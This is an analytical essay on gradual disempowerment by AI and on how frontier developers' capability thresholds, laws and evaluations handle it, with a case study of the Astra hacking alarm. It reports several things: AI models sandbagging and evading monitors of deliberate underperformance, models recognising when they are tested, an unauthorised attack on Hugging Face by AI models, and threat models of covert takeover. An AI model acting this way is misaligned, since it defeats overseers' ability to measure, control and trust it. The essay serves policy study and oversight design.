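Workers can become richer even as labour's share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income and workers receive 60. If AI raises output to 150 and workers receive 75, they are 25% richer, but their share has fallen from 60% to 50%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds this combination in its main model, where AI lowers labour's share only if it can replace labour fairly easily. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages while reducing labour's share, though it warns that inequality would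 grow and wages in some sectors could fall. A government that intervened whenever labour's share fell might therefore block changes that most workers would welcome.

Economic statistics also arrive late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its revised figures for April to June on 3 September. A delay of a few months hardly matters if the process takes decades, but it matters more if there is a tipping point. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of May 2010. Automated trading had spread through American stock markets for years. Then, in less than half an hour, one large sale followed by selling from high-speed algorithms helped erase almost $1 trillion in market value, and prices rebounded. Regulators could have counted the automated trades beforehand and still not known what level was dangerous.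 Investors recovered most of their money that day, but a society that gradually lost control might also lose the means to recover.

### Who would have to respond

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes each danger as a hazard that leads to an event and then to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous biological capabilities, which a developer can restrict before releasing it. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is general capability, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. A developer can't do much about general capability without removing what makes the product useful, which means that much of the risk management has to come later in the pathway.

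Surveys of AI use give the earliest warning of a gradual loss of control, but they provide little evidence of harm. Labour's share of income gives the next warning, and measures of whether households can afford food and housing give the last. Those household measures would be the most persuasive, but they would leave the least time to respond. They would also miss relative disempowerment entirely, because people would still be living comfortably.

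Responsibility for responding would also be split among employers, legislators, tax authorities and welfare agencies, none of which has to act when an indicator reaches a particular level. They may not see a problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh expect AI to make America much richer, even as labour's share sets record lows. The country could grow richer while labour's share falls, so the optimists might be right about living standards but wrong about who holds power.

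*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines governments that keep sending emergency relief to collapsing industries while nobody deals with the slow decline in people's economic role. The scenario is speculative and isn't evidence that governments will behave this way, but it identifies a weakness of slow indicators, which is that governments always have something more urgent to deal with.

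### When governments have acted on a slow warning

Governments sometimes act on indicators that change slowly. In 1974, scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners, might be destroying the ozone layer. The damage was invisible, built up over years, and came from products that people liked. In 1987, governments nevertheless signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out such chemicals, and it came into force in 1989. They didn't need to know exactly how much ozone the world could safely lose before they acted.

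An indicator that makes a poor tripwire can still help persuade people that a problem exists and show whether their response is working. Several indicators together would be more convincing than one. If only labour's share fell, inflation or a change in tax rules could explain it. Those explanations would be much less convincing if people were also working fewer hours, governments were collecting less from wages, and reviewers were missing most of the errors planted in AI recommendations. The American figures for mid-2026 don't show that pattern, since labour's share fell while hours worked rose slightly.

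The ozone problem was easier in two important ways. Nobody benefited from ozone loss itself, and manufacturers could make refrigerators with other chemicals, whereas customers often buy AI because it replaces human work. Governments also had as much power to act in 1987 as in 1974, but gradual disempowerment would weaken the people and institutions that had to respond to it.

Thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty. If AI reduced labour's share of income at the historical rate of about one percentage point every five to ten years, the share would fall by only one to three points during a similar delay. If AI caused a ten-point fall within five years, a treaty that took thirteen years would come at least eight years after the fall.

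## How the search for chokepoints shapes company thresholds and laws

AI companies have promised to act when their models reach particular levels of ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, and capability thresholds are one of the elements they share. No agency has a similar obligation to respond if labour's share of income falls to a particular level.

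These policies assume that a short list of capabilities is enough. OpenAI writes in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it believes "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes something close to a search for chokepoints. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause it. If a model reaches none of these thresholds, Google treats its risk as acceptable, because the model shouldn't have the abilities that severe harm requires. But if Google has missed a path, a model could cause severe harm without reaching any threshold.

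### One threshold, from threat to safeguard

Companies get from a feared outcome to a rule in five stages. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons shows how.

1. **Choose a threat.** Terrorists or other non-state groups attack with known biological or chemical agents more often than they otherwise would.
2. **Name the capability.** The model helps people with biological and chemical research, including expert advice and laboratory work.
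3. **Set a level.** The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with only a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021.
4. **Design a proxy test.** Experts write tests on the five steps of making a biological weapon, which OpenAI calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online.
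5. **Attach safeguards.** OpenAI must protect the model from theft, and must have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

OpenAI decides in advance which scores on the automated tests suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. An internal group then reviews the results and can ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study, before making a recommendation to the company's leaders.

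A proxy test can be a poor measure of the threat, because a model can do very well on a written test without helping a novice make anything. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts tried to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet. (If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, just over half of the AI group would have.) But a trial with 153 people in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task.

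This kind of error is fairly safe, since the company just adds safeguards too early. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Mistakes at the first stage are worse, because a threat that nobody chooses gets no test and no safeguard.

Companies can test the safeguards too. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen conversations for requests for help with biological weapons, and it pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal of building an internal method that finds these workarounds at least as well as all the outsiders combined. The company marked the goal complete in October 2026.

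### What the three companies track

The table compares OpenAI's framework from April 2025, Google's from April 2026 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. "Studied" means the company researches the capability but hasn't set a level that triggers safeguards.

| Capability | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
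| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Studied | Threshold | – |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold | – |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Manipulation | – | Exploratory threshold | – |
| Evading oversight | Studied | Early threshold | Part of a broader threshold |
| Autonomous replication | Studied | – | – |

Each of the seven AI takeover scenarios compared earlier involved at least one of automated AI research, hacking and mass deployment. OpenAI and Google have thresholds for the first two, but not for mass deployment. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, but it comes closest to having one for mass deployment. One of its thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to act autonomously and covertly. Anthropic expects this to matter mostly inside AI companies at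 first, and later in governments.

Autonomous replication used to be more prominent in company thresholds. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. The company dropped that trigger in 2024 because it no longer thought the level of ability it had chosen justified those safeguards.

Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. At OpenAI, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. In April 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what would be sufficient at Critical, so its rule was to halt further development until it had. (It first put a model at that level in September 2026, when it judged that Astra's hacking abilities qualified, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).)

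Google requires a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases a model that has crossed one of its main thresholds. For AI research, the rule also covers high-risk use inside the company. It doesn't cover further development, so Google could keep training the model in the meantime.

Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It used to promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has said it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because if careful companies stopped, careless ones would set the pace. It promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and it doesn't. Otherwise its main obligation is to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The other two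 companies also take competitors into account. OpenAI, for example, can relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them, though it must announce this and stay more cautious than the rival.

The safeguards that a threshold triggers can also address the wrong threat. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that hacking is the only category where OpenAI's thresholds trigger safeguards against a misaligned model. At the High level for AI research, the table of safeguards requires only security against theft, but in Bostrom's scenario and *AI 2027*, the danger is the AI doing the research. OpenAI does mention a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model reaches High in any category.

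### When AI research counts as automated

All three companies have a threshold for automated AI research, but they put it in very different places. Anthropic's applies if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also applies if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The company gives an example of what doubling means. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, that is a ninefold gain. A year at double speed contains two normal years of progress, so the gain is

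9 × 9 = 81.

OpenAI's Critical level requires either an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. Google's lower threshold requires AI progress to accelerate "substantially" and gives no number. A doubling of the speed of AI progress would meet Anthropic's threshold if automation was a plausible cause, might meet Google's, and would fall well short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's.

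Even one company's definition can be hard to apply. Anthropic revised its own in April and July 2026 and admits that the definition "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR had extensive access to private data but couldn't say for certain whether the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that they had, although METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low.

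On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the main threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. Twenty days later it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's policy allows such a pause at any time but requires one only in certain situations involving competitors.

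### What happened to persuasion

Persuasion was the only capability on all five lists compared earlier, yet of these three companies only Google has a threshold for it. OpenAI had one until April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that OpenAI would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigns and investigating influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

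Google did the opposite five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google added a category to the document called harmful manipulation, for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. A company representative said Google had developed new tests, some with human participants. The threshold is still exploratory in the document's 2026 version. Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself.

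The two companies may not disagree much about the facts. OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion failed, but its point about societal solutions suggests it also expects people to have time to respond. Google accounts for the slower harm when it decides how closely to guard a model, but still tests for the ability. Google's approach seems better, because a company that has stopped testing may not notice if the harm speeds up.

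OpenAI has since had to bring the subject back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with laws in California and the European Union and includes harmful manipulation as one of four risks. The framework sets no levels for this risk, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing a model beforehand. That is reasonable for propaganda, which needs an audience as well as a skilled writer. Testing a model wouldn't show whether anyone would listen to its propaganda, but investigators can find a network of fake accounts once it is operating.

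Monitoring customers would do much less to stop an AI that persuades its own developers to switch off its safeguards, the case that worried Karnofsky most. OpenAI studies parts of this problem in two of its research categories. The one for long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it, and the other covers deception that undermines safeguards.

### How OpenAI decides what to track

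OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
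4. **Net new:** nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

They resemble Karnofsky's criteria for tripwires, though his don't require the harm to be fast or irreversible.

The word "or" in the fifth criterion allows it to cover gradual disempowerment, even though the criterion seems written to exclude it. A slow loss of control that nobody could reverse would qualify because it would be irremediable. OpenAI already uses the criterion this way for AI self-improvement, which it tracks partly because the risk is "potentially irremediable".

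The measurability criterion is a much bigger obstacle because it requires a test of a model's capabilities, so evidence from wages, taxes or courts wouldn't count, however good it was. The severity criterion also excludes relative disempowerment, which could happen without any deaths and during an economic boom. OpenAI's rules therefore exclude much of gradual disempowerment before anyone looks at the evidence, mainly because of how they define measurement and harm.

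The same problem affects sudden takeovers. All seven AI takeover scenarios seemed to require covert planning, but it is hard to test for. The closest categories in OpenAI's framework are sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, and undermining safeguards, and both are only research categories. OpenAI promises to develop better tests for them and could start tracking them later. If a model seems to be sandbagging, OpenAI can assume a cautious upper limit for its true ability.

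Google went further in April 2026 by adding an early threshold for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that, without further safeguards, it can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. When a model reaches this threshold, Google regularly reviews the risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. Google can apply the threshold without a precise test for covert planning, because it depends on what Google can't rule out.

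### The case for a narrow framework

A company can reasonably reply that a framework for its own models should cover only what it can test and act on. If OpenAI set a threshold for replacing office workers and a model crossed it, OpenAI couldn't reform the tax system or write a labour law. It could refuse to sell the model, but customers would probably buy a similar one elsewhere. A promise that nobody expects the company to keep might also weaken the promises it can keep. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* makes a similar point about the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, judging it better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company won't follow.

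A company with a narrow framework can still work on other problems. Anthropic covers some of them in its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get enough attention.

This is a good argument against putting a tripwire for gradual disempowerment in a company's framework, but a much weaker one for leaving the subject out entirely, because companies can measure more than their models' abilities. Sharma and colleagues, for example, measured Claude's effects on its users. A framework could require a company to publish such figures regularly without requiring it to halt anything.

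The argument also applies only to companies. A government can change taxes, employment law and the rules for its own ministries, so it has less reason to limit itself to problems a developer can fix.

### How the laws define risk

GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 is probably the clearest example. Lawmakers chose which threats it covers, but large developers write their own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and must publish what they write.

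SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's own framework starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, so the law applies to much smaller disasters. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

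- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The requirement of a single incident excludes gradual disempowerment. If AI slowly replaced workers, officials and soldiers over twenty years, there would be no such incident. A sudden but bloodless takeover might not clearly qualify either. In Christiano's example of an army whose automated forces ignore their orders, the model would have evaded control without hurting anyone, although the lost equipment would probably be worth more than $1 billion.

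New York's legislature originally wrote the RAISE Act around "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, caused by the same kinds of weapon or by AI conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. Lawmakers have since amended the act to follow California's definition closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state lists mass persuasion as a threat.

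The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly. Such a risk can involve harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", and it doesn't have to involve a single incident or a minimum number of deaths. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

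The definition of loss of control is about individual models, so it leaves out gradual disempowerment. OpenAI words it as "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, every model could obey its owner and have a working off switch. People would still lose control of their institutions, because they would depend on the models too much to turn them off.

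The Code has still led OpenAI to be more specific about covert behaviour, which its main framework treats only as a subject for study. OpenAI's compliance document sets three provisional levels for loss of control. At the middle level, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. At the highest, monitoring of the model and its reasoning "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". A company could therefore find it very hard to confirm through monitoring that a model had reached the highest level, and would have to act on signs from the middle one.

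The Code also requires developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. Developers largely decide which other risks qualify, so a company could include gradual disempowerment, but OpenAI's document currently covers only the same four.

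## Whether capability tests give warning in time

Company thresholds, and the laws built on them, work only if tests detect a capability before it can cause harm and early enough for people to respond.

How early a test must come depends on who might use the ability. Criminals can't misuse a model until a company releases it or someone steals it, so a test between training and release may be soon enough. An AI system acting against its developer could use its abilities before release, during training, ordinary work inside the company, or the test itself. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real computer systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

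### What a reassuring result takes for granted

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what a developer assumes when it concludes from a test that a model is safe. (Both worked at MIRI.) For a model that already exists, there are three assumptions:

- **Threats:** the testers have thought of every way the model could cause harm.
- **Proxies:** a model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous task either.
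- **Elicitation:** the testers have got the model to perform as well as it can.

Developers also want to know whether their next model will be dangerous. They look for precursors, which are weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. The same three assumptions then have to hold for models that nobody has built yet, along with four more:

- the dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor;
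- the gap between the two is wide enough for a test to catch the precursor in time;
- the developer tracks everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms;
- the developer's forecasts are accurate.

The claim that a precursor is necessary is a smaller version of the one-chokepoint claim, about how a model develops. It is sometimes plausible. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with a complicated hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can rigorously justify the claim, because researchers have no good way to work out which abilities will arise first.

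They think the assumptions are easier to defend for misuse, because testers then only need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model. Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training. For an AI acting on its own, testers would have to find the full extent of its abilities, including any it could use in ways no human would think of.

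A second paper, Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), concludes that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound. A model that breaks into a network during a test clearly has that ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. A developer can therefore use tests to learn the latest point at which it must act, but not to establish that it is safe to wait.

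Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that regulators stop development if the justification is inadequate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes something similar, and warns that completing a documentation checklist doesn't establish that a measurement supports the claim based on it. Barnett and Thiergart's rule, taken literally, would probably stop most frontier development, since they think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions. Requiring developers only to publish the assumptions would be much weaker, but it would let readers see which parts of a safety case were guesses.

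### Safety buffers

Google DeepMind's thresholds describe what a model could do in the world and don't specify a score on any test. The thresholds therefore still make sense after a test goes out of date, but somebody has to decide which score should count as a warning.

The company's answer, in its first framework from 2024, was to set an alert at a lower level than the threshold itself. The distance between them is the safety buffer, and it has to cover all the progress a model might make before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind aimed to test again whenever effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.)

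Suppose a model reaches the alert level at 1 unit of effective compute and becomes dangerous at 10. In the worst case, the developer tests just before 1 unit, finds nothing, and tests again at about 6. The developer still gets a warning, but must respond before effective compute even doubles again. If the model instead becomes dangerous at 4 units, the developer may learn from the next test that the model has passed the alert level and is already dangerous.

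More frequent tests would fix that problem, but they wouldn't help if the precursor and the dangerous ability arrived at the same moment. Barnett and Thiergart think this could happen if a third factor produced both. For example, a better way of prompting models could improve both abilities at once, without further training.

### How tests miss

Weak prompting or tools can make a model look much less capable than it is. In one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. With better tools from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, warns in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models without their tools and surrounding software still materially understates the risk. So a model can become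 more dangerous after it passes a test, if someone builds better tools for it.

A test task can also differ from the real one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses simulated company networks called cyber ranges. As of early 2026, these had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model that succeeded there might have been caught on a real network. The tests can also underestimate a model, since a real network is usually larger and has users whom an attacker can trick.

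Two sets of tests on the same model can give different impressions. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports giving OpenAI's model 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In expert-led tests at OpenAI, however, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. A developer relying only on Irregular's results could reasonably have given Astra a lower rating.

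Abilities can also become useful abruptly after steady progress, because real attacks require many steps in a row. The institute's range The Last Ones has 32. If a model has the same chance of completing each step and can't recover from a failure, its chance of finishing is that number multiplied by itself 32 times:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 3% |
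| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

The model improves by only nine percentage points per step, yet it goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding. These figures are only an illustration, because real models can recover from mistakes. But something similar happened on Zero Energy, a harder range, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. On Irregular's challenges, the improvement between the same two models was large but much less sudden, from 15% to 38%.

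Testers can reduce this problem by scoring partial progress. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in only 3 of 10 attempts, but the AI Security Institute also reported that it completed an average of 22 steps. A rising average can give some warning before any model finishes.

Once models get nearly everything right, a test is saturated and can't distinguish a slightly dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

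Building a good test can take longer than the test stays useful. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months on Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time anyone used it. A test that models have solved has at least given one warning. The danger is greater if models have yet to reach a company's higher threshold and the company has no test left that can detect when they do.

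Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation that replayed internal coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, the rate was 41.1% at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo had only three days for testing. Partly because of this awareness, it concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment.

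Those tests concerned what Astra would choose to do. In a capability test, the worry is that a model underperforms on purpose. Astra could do this when researchers told it to, and it evaded monitors designed to detect deliberate underperformance. The system card doesn't report Astra hiding its hacking ability without being told to. Its record scores make that less likely, but they don't rule out that it could have scored higher.

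### When misses share a cause

A developer can compensate for unreliable tests by monitoring several steps on the same route to a takeover. Suppose there are three such steps and tests catch each one 80% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

But if every miss has the same cause, the three tests fail together, and the developer misses the whole route in 20% of cases. That is 25 times as often as if the misses were independent, even though each test is just as good.

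A mixture of shared and independent failures is more realistic than either alone. Suppose that 10% of the time the model recognises all three tests and underperforms on them, and that otherwise each test misses independently about 11% of the time. Each test still detects the step it monitors 80% of the time, but all three miss in about 10% of cases. A fourth test of the same kind would hardly help, because the model would recognise that one too.

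Some problems are more likely than others to affect several tests. A poor stand-in for laboratory work makes a biology test unreliable but shouldn't affect a hacking test. Outdated tools, a rushed testing period or a model that recognises evaluations could weaken every test. A developer worried about these shared problems would gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model does in ordinary use, than from more tests.

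### The Astra case

In 2026, OpenAI's Astra provided a real test of this kind of warning for hacking ability, which three of the seven takeover scenarios compared earlier require.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical threshold. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the previous night, after several days of internal tests. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

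- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI tightened security around Astra, with isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and evaluations, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

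Ten days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. PCWPlus' *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*, which relays the report, says this happened at the end of July and that OpenAI moved the work to existing teams that deal separately with risks such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI split up the team about a week before Astra triggered the warning. OpenAI still assessed the model and announced the result, so the reorganisation didn't prevent this warning, but it might make it less clear who is responsible for the next one.

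On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Staff were expected to pause any activity the system flagged as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

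The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra and initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

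Three months later, on 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models broke into Zero Energy, the hardest network the institute had built. Earlier ranges had contained a planted way in, but Zero Energy had none. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer version, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. The median cost per success was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

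Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes important limits to the result. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching the network, so the test didn't measure whether the models could avoid being caught. A setup error also gave them more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. But the institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", and GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or better prompting.

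### Whether the alarm worked

OpenAI's own tests flagged Astra before its release, and the company acted on a suspicion 25 days before it had proof. The institute's results support the rating, although Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is a better record than Barnett and Thiergart's analysis might suggest, but hacking is probably the easiest case, because testers can run real attacks in a simulated network and see at once whether they worked, which they can't do with a pathogen or a coup.

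The warning gave the public 27 days' notice before the release, which was useful against misuse because outsiders couldn't yet use the model. It came late for the danger that Astra itself might act against its developer, because Astra was already in use inside OpenAI. Some of that work had to stop because it didn't meet the security requirements for a model this capable. These safeguards are supposed to apply during development, so OpenAI should ideally have had them ready before a model reached the Critical level.

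OpenAI had some earlier notice, because it had released its first model with a High rating for hacking in February, about six months before the August alarm. High in effect served as a precursor to Critical, and six months was a reasonable buffer. But many of the stronger controls came only after that alarm and the July attack on Hugging Face. Earlier models, none rated Critical, carried out that attack, so serious unauthorised hacking began below the level at which the strictest safeguards applied.

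The effect of the alarm is harder to judge because the attack on Hugging Face had already forced OpenAI to act. The August statement gives both events as reasons for slowing down, but OpenAI later described the two-week training pause as a response to the attack. The clearest effects of the alarm itself are monitoring of all Astra's tool use, the strictest security controls, and limits on who can use its most advanced hacking abilities.

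The warning didn't stop development for long. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI, points out that OpenAI's framework called for a halt at the Critical level. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements. That may be consistent with the framework, but OpenAI decided for itself which safeguards were adequate. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which also reached the Critical level and could break into the same network for less than half the cost.

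The alarm also gave everyone else time to prepare, though nobody knows how much. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that these attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. Attackers would have far more freedom with an open model as capable as Astra, because they could remove its safeguards.

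In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. A lag of that length, counted from the August 2026 announcement, would give defenders until some time between February and June 2027. A hospital that started replacing its old software on the day of the announcement could easily need longer. The institute has since measured a smaller gap, though it cautions that this doesn't predict how quickly open models will match the most recent advances.

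## Whether to watch access and conduct as well as capability

Astra is equally good at hacking whether it is formatting a spreadsheet or running a company's servers. It has already crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, so testing that ability again would do little to show which job is more dangerous. Knowing what Astra can access in each job and what it tries to do there would be more useful.

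A simple model shows why access and conduct matter more as AI improves. Let M be the chance that an agent is able to cause a certain harm, A the chance that an able agent attempts it, and S the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. The risk is then

M × A × S.

Suppose A is 10% and S is 50%. A weak model with M at 2% poses a risk of 0.1%. If M rises to 90%, the risk rises to 4.5%, so the developer has good reason to watch for that change. But any further rise in M can add at most half a percentage point, whereas halving either A or S would cut the risk to 2.25%.

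These numbers are invented. The three factors also aren't independent, because a more capable agent is usually better at getting past safeguards too. Capability therefore always matters, but a capability threshold is much less informative once every leading model is above it.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses AI agents working inside AI companies in terms of means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. Means correspond to capability, and motive to propensity. Opportunity is broader than access because it also depends on whether anyone is watching and could intervene.

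Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company's use of AI instead of a single model about to be released, because the danger can arise before any release.

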